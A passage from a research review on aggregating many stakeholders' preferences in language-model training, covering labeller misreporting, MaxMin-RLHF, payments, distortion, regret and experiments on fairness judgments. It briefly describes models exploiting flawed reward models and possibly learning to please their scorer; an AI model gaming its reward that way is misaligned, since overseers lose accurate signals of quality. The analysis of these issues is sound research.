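| 2 | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Infinity (maximin) | 18.2% | 5.3% |

A stakeholder can get a larger share by posing as a utility monster when γ is below 1, or as hard to help when γ is above 1. Larger lies bring larger shares. Under maximin, someone who claims a gain of 0.01 gets 91.7 of the 100 units, the same as someone who really has that gain. If all ten stakeholders tell the same lie, each gets 10% again, but each then has a reason to exaggerate further.

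Neither lie has any effect under the Nash product, but other lies do. Suppose everyone's welfare really rises with the square root of the amount they receive. A person who claims that theirs rises linearly, and so appears indifferent to risk, raises their share from 10% to 18.2%. Under Nash bargaining where welfare does rise linearly, a person who falsely claims a fallback of 20 units gets 28.

Normalisation doesn't remove the incentive to misreport either. If each person's scores run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, people can exaggerate by scoring every option they fairly like at 1 and all the others at 0. Variance normalisation penalises that kind of exaggeration, but it would reward anyone who could pass as the one-option stakeholder.

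### Lying to a system that learns from feedback

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting, whatever the others report. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), ordinary RLHF is not always strategyproof. When the people who label answers disagree for reasons the system can't observe, training implicitly scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives, as in a voting method called the Borda count. A labeller can then help a favourite answer by marking down its closest rival.

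*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two methods designed for labellers with different preferences can also be manipulated. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, applies maximin. In the paper's example, the first labeller values answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 0.75, while the second values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. If both report honestly, the system picks A, because its lowest value (0.5) is higher than B's (0.375). If the first labeller pretends that A is worth nothing to them, A's lowest value drops to 0 and the system picks B, which raises that labeller's utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

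The other method maximises total utility, and one labeller who lies can make it choose a much worse answer for everyone else. Suppose answer B is almost worthless but has a conspicuous feature that nobody cares about. A labeller who gets a tiny benefit from B, and none from the answer everyone else wants, can claim to care enormously about that feature. The system then picks B, and the others lose almost all the benefit they would have got from the answer they wanted.

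Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any method that prevents all such lies (a "strategyproof" method) can produce as little as 1/k of the best achievable total value. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries, under which a strategyproof voting rule has to let one voter decide, choose between two fixed options, or randomise among rules of these kinds. Suppose ten people each have a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. An equal lottery over the favourites is strategyproof and produces a total of 1, while the compromise would produce 9.9.

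The proof allows any pattern of preferences, so stronger assumptions can give better results. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Their method estimates every labeller's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. If nine people give a feature a weight of −1 and the tenth gives it 100, the median is −1, and it is still −1 if the tenth claims a million. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

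The possible benefit from lying shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. It doesn't disappear, because errors in the estimates can shift a median. With enough labellers and enough comparisons from each, the policy also approaches the one with the highest average utility.

This second guarantee requires the median weights of a large group to be close to the average ones. In the example of the nine and the tenth, the average is 9.1 but the median is negative. The method therefore ignores a real utility monster as well as a false one. It also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. A fixed budget breaks this assumption, since giving one stakeholder more leaves less for the rest, so the guarantees don't cover the division of the 100 units.

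Wojtowicz and colleagues also work with weighted features, but let people vote on each question the system will face. Only the side a person takes counts, so exaggerating how strongly they feel achieves nothing. They prove that the procedure is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for a side never hurts that side. An equal lottery over people is a special case. They also find that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof procedure of this kind when labellers answer consistently and face the same mix of questions that the model will later face. They assume a model that gives each answer about as often as labellers chose it, which explains the apparent conflict with the result about the Borda count. A system that always gives the highest-scoring answer gives labellers more reason to lie.

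Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an equal lottery, because it ignores how strongly people feel, can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total, for instance when a few people care enormously about something that most people mildly oppose. They also estimated the loss on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, and found that it was limited. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which considerations counted in favour of an option but differed on how much each one counted. These results are encouraging for similar decisions, but the participants had little reason to lie, and the loss could be much larger in a system that attracts people with opposed interests.

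### Making people pay for their influence

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile under a rule that still counts strength of preference. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which is a function that scores possible answers by how much the group likes them. The provider maximises the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

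Without payments, a group that places some value on every answer can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group for the loss that its participation causes the others. If the other groups would get a total value of 50 without the group and get 42 with it, the group pays 8. A lie that pulls the model further towards one group raises that group's payment by at least as much as the group gains. If the system's estimate of a reward is off by at most ε for any answer, a group of w members can gain no more than 2wε by lying.

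The researchers tested this with Llama-2 7B, a small language model, and two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. In a second test, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good ones. When a group exaggerated its size or its differences from the other group, the resulting model suited it better. Once the researchers included the payments, however, truthful reporting left the group best off in every case. They tried only these two kinds of lie, and they chose among a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

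Calculating exact payments would require an extra training run for each group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest either comparing models saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can make some payments negative. The payments also don't work with MaxMin-RLHF or the Nash product, whose objectives are not sums of the groups' rewards. Designers who choose one of those rules to limit capture therefore can't use these payments to keep reports honest.

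Money also brings back the problem of a common scale. The scheme treats a group's reward as worth a fixed amount of money, which may be reasonable for hospitals buying a service together. But among individuals, a rich person may be willing to pay more for a trivial benefit than a poor person can pay for a vital one.

All these methods take people's real preferences as given. Baum (2024) warns that someone could bias an AI system by manipulating the values of the society it follows, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. If a campaign changes what people sincerely want, their reports will be honest, and neither medians nor payments will undo its effect.

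## Aggregation in the training of language models

RLHF implicitly applies an aggregation rule when it turns many people's comparisons into a single reward. In this section, "utility" means how strongly a user prefers an answer, and we assume that all users report their preferences honestly.

### How comparisons become a reward

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a procedure with three steps:

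1. Users compare pairs of answers and pick the one they like better.
2. The developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They choose the scores that best explain all the users' choices, as if one person had made them.
3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, but limit how far it can move from the original model.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person picks answer A over answer B with probability

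1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

Here u(A) and u(B) are that person's utilities, from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If β is close to zero, everyone chooses almost at random, and if it is very large, everyone nearly always picks the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows this formula with their own utilities. The developers still fit one set of scores to everyone's choices, so they train the model to please what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user".

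Suppose nine users get a utility of 0.05 from answer A and nothing from B, while a tenth gets 1 from B and nothing from A. B has the higher total utility, 1 to 0.45. If β is 5, each of the nine picks A 56% of the time and the tenth picks B more than 99% of the time, so A wins 50.7% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. If β is 1, the nine pick A only 51% of the time, the tenth picks B 73% of the time, and B gets the higher score.

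A stronger preference therefore affects the data only by making a person's choices more consistent. When β is high, even slight preferences produce consistent choices, so a user who hardly cares looks the same as one who cares deeply. Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons by one person would reveal that person's utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant, but in practice a user may make only one comparison.

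RLHF limits the influence of utility monsters because no one can choose their preferred answer more than 100% of the time. Suppose β is 1 and utilities can exceed 1, as in the ten-stakeholder example. A user who gains 1 unit from the better of two answers picks it 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above chance. A utility monster who gains 100 units picks it almost every time, 50 points above chance, and so counts for about two ordinary users instead of 100. Someone who gains 0.01 units is only a quarter of a point above chance and counts for about a ninetieth of an ordinary user, so RLHF, like the sum rule, gives hardly any weight to people who gain very little.

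A larger danger is that RLHF exaggerates majorities. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this effect for two possible answers that the original model gives equally often. The trained model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it, raised to a power. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model raises the power, which can be 10 or even 100. If 60% of people prefer A, a power of 10 makes the model give A 98% of the time. A lottery that picked a person at random and gave their preferred answer would give A 60% of the time. This effect harms an outvoted minority, so it isn't capture by one stakeholder.

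### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility a training method loses. They divide the highest average utility that any model could achieve by the average utility of the trained model. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations of users, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1. In the example with β at 5, a model that always gives answer A has a ratio of 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

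Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5.0 when it is 10. The proof uses populations with different utilities that produce the same pattern of comparisons, so that no method could tell them apart.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about β when the model can move freely away from the original, and can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to it. In some cases where the two compared answers aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no bound that depends only on β.

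*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a narrower cause, a difference between the answers that users compare and those the original model tends to give. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

A small example suggests why the choice of comparisons matters. Five of ten users get a utility of 1 from answer A, and the other five get 0. All ten get 0.3 from B and 0 from C. With β at 10, A beats B in 52% of comparisons, which is right because A has the higher average utility. But A beats C only 75% of the time, because half the users are indifferent between them, while B beats C 95% of the time. If most of the comparisons involve C, B gets a higher score than A, even if the model would almost never have given answer C.

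Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards. If answers appear in the comparisons as often as in the original model's output, distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for NLHF, though possibly by a larger factor. Otherwise, under typical limits on how far the model can move, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. B is the logarithm of the largest ratio, in either direction, between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and in the model's output. A ratio of 20 makes B about 3 and a ratio of 400 makes it about 6, so only an extreme mismatch increases distortion greatly. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually fail simply because users disagree. Developers can reduce the distortion by collecting comparisons of their own model's answers.

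Low distortion does not prevent capture, because distortion compares a method with the sum rule. If utilities could be as large as a utility monster's, a method with a distortion of 1 would give the monster whatever it wanted. Gölz and colleagues avoid this case by limiting everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1. Average utility can also be high while a particular group does badly.

### Different answers for different groups

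In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) try to give every group a guarantee like the one NLHF gives the whole population. They use the fact that a chatbot often has some information about its users and can answer them differently. If half the users want only answer A and the other half want only B, any single mix of the two answers gives an average utility of 0.5. A model that can identify which half a user belongs to can achieve 1 by giving each user the answer they want.

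A user can belong to several groups at once, such as young people, parents and experts, and there can be too many combinations to train a separate model for each. An algorithm called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) instead keeps one mix of answers per group and gives each user a weighted average of the mixes for all their groups. After each comparison, it shifts the mixes for that user's groups towards the winning answer. It also gives more weight to groups whose mixes did better than the weighted average the user received.

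With enough data, every group's distortion, measured against the single mix that would be best for that group, falls to or below the limit that Gölz and colleagues found. Adding groups requires only a little more data, but small groups require many more comparisons in total because few of the sampled users belong to them. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the model can move far enough to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

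The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They formed six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each algorithm received one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers then used other people's ratings to measure how well the resulting mix suited each group. In a parallel test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

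| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with separate groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.08 means the worst-served group got about 93% of the utility it could have had from one mix, compared with 78% at 1.28. In the coffee test, both methods that learned one mix for everyone raised average utility but made several groups worse off than a random coffee would have. Random choice did badly in the other test partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

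Brodkey and colleagues assumed in these tests that people always choose the option they rate higher. Their theory guarantees nothing in that case, so the good results are somewhat reassuring. However, they did not train a language model, and they chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data. The method also depends on giving different people different answers, so it can't help a system that must use one policy for everyone.

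### Training for the worst-off group

If everyone must share one model, developers can train it for whichever group it serves worst. In 2024, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to language models in this way. Their method has two stages:

1. The developers start with one reward model per group, without knowing who belongs to which group. They assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, refit each reward model to its assigned users, and repeat until the groups settle.
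2. At each step of training, they calculate the language model's average reward for every group. They then update the model to raise the lowest of these, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

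A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The researchers first showed that an ordinary reward model predicts a minority's choices poorly. When the two groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%, so its predictions for the minority were worse than chance.

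They then trained language models for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Pair | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, first group ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 1 | Second | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
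| 2 | First | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| 2 | Second | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | First | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| 3 | Second | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the second group in every pair without hurting the first. But it appears to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column of results, where its advantage for the second group is only 2 to 8 percentage points. The researchers used 50 test questions, so chance could shift a win rate by about 7 points. They also had no group that was hard to help, and maximin doesn't have to sacrifice either group when one model can please both.

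Neither stage puts the groups' rewards on one scale. This is a serious gap, because maximin compares reward levels across groups, and a reward model learned from comparisons has no natural zero. Suppose one group's reward model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another group's gives them 0 and 3. Maximin selects B, whose lower score is 1, over A, whose lower score is 0. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores doesn't change the choices they predict, but maximin now selects A, because A's lower score is 2 and B's is still 1. Which group counts as worst off can therefore depend on an arbitrary constant. Groups that choose more consistently will also have reward models with larger differences between scores, even if their members don't care more about the answers.

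### A noisy group as the hard-to-help stakeholder

Machine learning researchers had already studied training for the worst-served group. In group distributionally robust optimisation, developers minimise the highest loss of any group, where loss measures a model's errors. If a group's data are very noisy, its loss stays high whatever the developers do, so that group can dominate training without benefiting much from it.

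*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a model has to predict outcomes for two groups with a single number. In the clean group, the outcome is always 0.1. In the noisy group, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best prediction is 0.5, and even that has an average squared error of 0.25. Only two models are available, one that predicts 0.3 and another that predicts 0.6. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss it could have had from any available model.

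| Prediction | Clean group's loss | Noisy group's loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-case training selects 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 but raises the clean group's by 0.21. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret instead, which selects 0.3. Regret is a group's loss minus the best achievable loss, so it excludes the noise that no model could have avoided.

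The example becomes a case of capture when there are more groups and the prediction can be chosen freely. Suppose there are nine clean groups and one noisy one. Worst-case training selects 0.5, the noisy group's favourite prediction, and leaves each clean group with a loss of 0.16. If the prediction were instead drawn at random from the ten groups' favourites, with an equal chance for each group, each clean group's average loss would be 0.016. Moving the prediction from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the noisy group's loss by only 0.01 and raises each clean group's loss by 0.07.

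Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3, halfway between the two favourites, and greatly reduces each clean group's loss, to 0.04. However, the noisy group still has as much influence as the other nine combined. Minimising the average loss would select 0.14.

### What regret gets wrong

Regret also removes the arbitrary constant that is a problem for MaxMin-RLHF. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards raises its best achievable reward by 5 too, so its regret doesn't change. Chakraborty and colleagues use a measure of this kind to show that ordinary RLHF fails minorities, though they then train on reward levels. But subtracting a constant doesn't put groups' gains on a common scale, so regret is vulnerable to a utility monster.

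In the ten-stakeholder example, each person's best outcome is to receive all 100 units. If the tenth gains 100 units of welfare per unit, their regret rises by 100 for every unit they don't get, while each other person's rises by 1. Minimising the largest regret therefore gives the tenth about 99 units and each of the others about 0.11. If the tenth gains only 0.01 per unit, their regret is at most 1, and they get nothing. Minimising the largest regret thus fails in the same way as the sum rule. Dividing each person's regret by their greatest possible gain would give everyone 10 units, but this again ignores how much people gain.

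Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which worst-case training makes the better choice. There are three models and two groups, with these losses:

| Model | First group's loss | Second group's loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising the largest regret selects B, which leaves the first group 0.01 better off and the second group 0.5 worse off than C would. Worst-case training selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

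The two methods disagree because of model A, which is perfect for the first group and terrible for the second. Neither method would select A, but including it gives the first group a large regret under both of the other models. If the developers had not considered A, the first group's regret would be 0 under B and 0.01 under C, and the regret method would select C as well. A group can therefore gain influence because an unrealistic option would suit it perfectly. Agarwal and Zhang warn that this could happen when the groups' best models are very different from one another, perhaps because each model fits chance patterns in that group's data.

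Minimising regret has also worked well in training for a different purpose, guarding against errors in a single reward model. As training continues, a language model can keep raising its score from a flawed reward model while its answers get worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) addresses this by minimising the largest regret under any reward function within a set range of the learned one.

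For a single question, the method spreads the model's output over several good answers. Suppose two answers have learned scores of 1 and 0.8. If the total error in the scores could be up to 1, the method gives the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the error could be at most 0.2, the method always gives the higher-scoring answer. When the possible error is very large, the method gives both answers almost equally often.

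The researchers compared training methods by their highest score on a separate "gold" reward, a stand-in for true quality. Their method reached 1.43, while two standard methods, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20. Worst-case training, which maximizes the lowest plausible reward, reached only 0.79. This is good evidence that worst-case training can be too cautious about uncertain rewards. It is only indirect evidence about stakeholders, because the competing reward functions represented possible errors in one objective rather than different people.

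### Minimum, average and adaptive rules

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which aimed to make a chatbot for emotional support both practically helpful and warm, two qualities that can compete. The researchers generated eight possible replies at each point in a conversation, and a language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 on both qualities. They then trained the chatbot to prefer the reply whose lower score was highest and to avoid the one whose lower score was lowest. Ties went to the reply with the higher total, which makes the rule leximin when there are two scores.

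On 406 turns from conversations not used in training, practical helpfulness rose to 0.72, from 0.53 for a baseline model trained to imitate human supporters, and warmth rose to 0.71 from 0.47. The lower of the two scores on each turn rose from an average of 0.37 to 0.64. In a second test, on price negotiation, the average lower score rose to 0.66, from 0.58 for an untrained baseline. The benefit depended on how unbalanced the baseline was. In full negotiations, where the baseline was already fairly balanced, the advantage was gone by the eighth turn.

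Tu and colleagues argue that adding up the scores would let a model sound warm without giving real help. Their main results don't test this, because they include no model trained on the summed scores. Some of the improvement may come from just training on better replies. The same language model scored both the training replies and the final results, so the chatbot may partly have learned to write replies which that model scores highly.

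In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared aggregation rules directly. They trained three small language models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, to predict how groups of people would answer survey questions. The groups were countries in one set of surveys and American demographic groups in another. Each group's reward ran from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the model's prediction matched an estimate of that group's views. For every group, a reward of 1 therefore meant a perfect match, which avoids the arbitrary zero in MaxMin-RLHF.

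The researchers trained on the average reward, on the lowest reward, and on an adaptive rule of their own. The adaptive rule keeps a running record of each group's rewards and gives more weight to groups whose rewards have been low. When all the groups' rewards are nearly equal, it switches to a plain average.

In most tests, the adaptive rule had both the highest average score and the highest score for the worst-served group. For example, when Gemma-2-2B predicted how opinion was divided in different countries, the rule's average score was 0.86 and its lowest was 0.84. The worst-served group scored up to 28% higher under the adaptive rule than under plain averaging. Training on the lowest reward is meant to help the worst-served group, but it often left that group with a lower score than the adaptive rule did. Srewa and colleagues think this is because it ignores the information in the other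 groups' rewards.

There were exceptions. When the smallest model predicted the division of opinion among American groups, training on the lowest reward gave a higher average than the adaptive rule, 0.82 against 0.78. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked survey answers by their popularity in each American group, the two rules gave these results:

| Rule | Average score | Worst-served group's score |
|---|---|---|
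| Lowest reward | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| Adaptive | 0.499 | 0.285 |

Compared with the adaptive rule, training on the lowest reward raised the worst-served group's score by 0.009 and lowered the average group score by 0.065. This resembles the effect of maximin when one stakeholder is hard to help. It isn't capture, because the average fell by only 13% and the scores don't show that the model followed one group's views at the expense of the rest.

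None of the experiments with MaxMin-RLHF, MINT, APPA or regret-based RLHF reported a single stakeholder capturing a trained language model's objective, but they were not designed to test for this. The MINT and regret-based experiments had no competing stakeholders, the MaxMin-RLHF experiments used pairs of groups that one model could satisfy, and the rewards in the APPA experiments all had the same range.

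The adaptive rule could still be vulnerable to capture. If one group's past rewards are 0.5 below those of nine others because no amount of training helps it much, APPA's formula gives that group about 94% of the total weight. It would then win a direct conflict with any one of the other groups unless that other group stood to gain well over 100 times as much. A test for capture would need to include a group like this and measure what happens to the other nine.

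## Which trade-offs people accept

Experiments on trained models show what an aggregation rule does, but not whether people would want a system to follow it. Psychologists and economists study this by describing how several people would fare under each option and asking participants to choose. "Utility" in this section means whatever benefit the researchers described, such as enjoyment of a drink or minutes saved. Many participants favour the worst-off person. But maximin leads to capture only when that person gains very little and others lose a lot, so a study shows support for maximin in such cases only if it asked participants about one.

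### Choosing a drink for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked Americans recruited online to imagine managing a hotel and choosing one drink to serve to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables of scores for how much each guest would enjoy four drinks. In one table, the pairs of scores were 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, and 2 and 12. The sum rule selects the third drink, with a total of 15. Maximin selects the second, because the less happy guest gets 5. The first drink leaves the guests most nearly equal, and the fourth gives one guest the highest score in the table.

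The researchers estimated which of these four aims best explained each person's choices. In some versions the manager was a robot, and in another, participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which one.

| Version | Participants | Maximin | Sum rule | Highest single score | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
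| Robot, guests are friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Robot, guests are strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Participant is one of the guests | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

The differences between versions were not statistically significant, so people seem to want roughly the same from a robot as from a human manager.

In a second experiment, 24 people chose two drinks in a row for the same guests. Maximin best described the choices of 87% of them when the researchers added up each guest's enjoyment over both rounds, but only 46% to 58% when they analysed each round separately. Participants apparently accepted a poor drink for one guest if the other round made up for it. An AI system that makes many decisions about the same people might therefore match people's judgments better by applying its rule to each person's running total.

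The experiment can't distinguish maximin from a more moderate priority for the worse off, because none of the four aims lies between maximin and the sum rule. In the table of drinks described above, every rule in the γ family with γ above about 1.5 selects the second drink, as maximin does. But these rules have very different effects on the hard-to-help tenth stakeholder, who gets 53 of the 100 units at γ = 2 and 92 under maximin.

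Neither guest was hard to help, since the scores were small positive numbers and no pair added up to more than 16. For each point the less happy guest gained, the other could lose at most 13. In the ten-stakeholder example, by contrast, the nine others lose 100 units of welfare under maximin for each unit the tenth gains.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees from separate fields, some much more sparsely planted than others. The other three players were bots, although most participants thought they were human. The participant decided whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the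 richer fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose before finding out, which philosophers call deciding behind a "veil of ignorance".

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but the study was small and the true figure could plausibly lie between 2.7 and 38. In two larger studies, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. In the last study, the researchers showed bar charts of the results but called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. Some of the support for the worst-off may therefore depend on describing them as "most disadvantaged".

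The researchers also gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged would now lose by that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil and would now lose by it, only 29% kept their choice.

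These results bear on the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi about how people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they made out of caution. In another study, the veil raised the odds of helping the disadvantaged by a factor of 4.5 even though participants knew that the other players were bots, which can't be treated unfairly.

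In the drinks experiment, by contrast, maximin fit the choices of fewer people behind the veil than in the other versions. Gates and colleagues noticed that people behind the veil also talked less about fairness and more about gambles and gifts. If the difference in maximin is real, the comparison groups could explain it. The hotel managers had nothing to gain, so they were already impartial, while most of the tree harvesters without a veil knew which principle would pay them more. A veil can make self-interested people more generous to the worst-off without having the same effect on impartial people.

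The tree game comes closer to the problem of the hard-to-help stakeholder, because the assistant harvested less when it helped disadvantaged players. But they still got a real benefit from its help. Participants also had to choose between two principles, even if they favoured a compromise. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles, partly because Frohlich and colleagues found in 1987 that people behind a veil of ignorance preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

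### The sum rule against the Nash product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested one such intermediate rule. They asked American adults which of three health proposals was the "best compromise" between three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, reduce costs or lengthen lives. In one case, the first proposal would save one group $1 per medical visit and the other two groups $101 each, while the second would save all three groups $51 each. The sum rule selects the first, by 203 to 153, and the Nash product selects the second, by 132,651 to 10,201.

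When the Nash product and the sum rule selected different proposals, 54% of answers followed the Nash product and 17% followed the sum rule. Random guessing would give each 33%. Charts raised support for the Nash product to between 67% and 76%. One chart showed each proposal's total as an area, which should have favoured the sum rule, but 76% of the people who saw it still chose the Nash product's proposal. The charts also seem to have helped people understand the task, because without them only 42% chose the best proposal when both rules selected the same one.

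All the benefits in these scenarios were 1, 51 or 101. Leximin ranks every combination of those three numbers in the same order as the Nash product does, so the answers support leximin equally well. The researchers ran a second set of scenarios with benefits anywhere from 1 to 101, where the two rules can disagree, and the Nash product again did better than the sum rule. They also report a strong preference for the Nash product over maximin. They cite another experiment, by Bruner, in which people preferred maximising the total to maximin. Support for maximin therefore seems to depend heavily on the alternatives researchers offer.

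None of the scenarios was designed to include a hard-to-help group. The random numbers may occasionally have given one group only small gains under every proposal, but the researchers described only what each group would gain, so participants could not tell whether a group was badly off to begin with.

The choice between the two rules often makes no difference. Moore and colleagues applied both to existing collections of moral judgments. The rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should spare, and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a project that lists values for and against an action. Moore and colleagues also describe earlier work in which researchers trained a language model to write statements that a divided group could agree on. The sum rule, the Nash product and maximin all improved the statements by similar amounts. The choice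 of rule would still matter in many cases for a system that makes millions of decisions.

### Language models on the same task

Moore and colleagues also gave the health scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed, it usually did no better than chance in the simpler scenarios, but it did better in those with more varied numbers. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. GPT-4 was evidently not just calculating the Nash product, since that would also have led it to the right proposal when the rules agreed.

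These models are now several generations old. Of the newer tests, Zhao and colleagues' rare-disease cases come closest to the problem of capture. In them, models preferred equal distribution to priority for the sickest, contrary to maximin. But the cases don't vary how much the patient would gain, so they can't show how small a benefit would have to be before a model stopped paying for it.

### When the worst-off have little to lose

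Economists have also tested how people respond to the conflict between non-aggregation and aggregation, two demands that no rule can fully meet along with the standard conditions. Their questionnaire in Britain and Norway included two changes in yearly income. In the first, people with £50,000 would each lose £1 so that someone with £10,000 could gain. In the second, a poor person would lose £1 so that richer people could gain £100 each. A majority accepted both changes, provided that the poor person gained enough in the first and enough richer people gained in the second. For the second change, 23% of the numbers respondents gave were the lowest possible, a single winner.

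The second change is the closest these experiments come to the case of the hard-to-help stakeholder. Maximin requires refusing it because the worst-off person would lose £1, even though each of the others would gain £100. Most people did not refuse. The match is imperfect because £1 is an amount of money, not welfare, and the richer people would only miss a gain, not become poor. Some respondents also argued that people are entitled to the income they have earned, which doesn't apply to a budget that nobody owns yet.

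Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, asked a representative British sample of 389 people to choose between health programmes. Participants first chose between curing 100 people of a fatal disorder and curing 100 of a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many nail patients, if any, would have to benefit before the two programmes were equally good. They answered the same questions with paraplegia in place of the nail disease. In 71% of answers about the nail disease, no number of cures was enough to match saving the 100 lives, compared with only 13% of answers about paraplegia.

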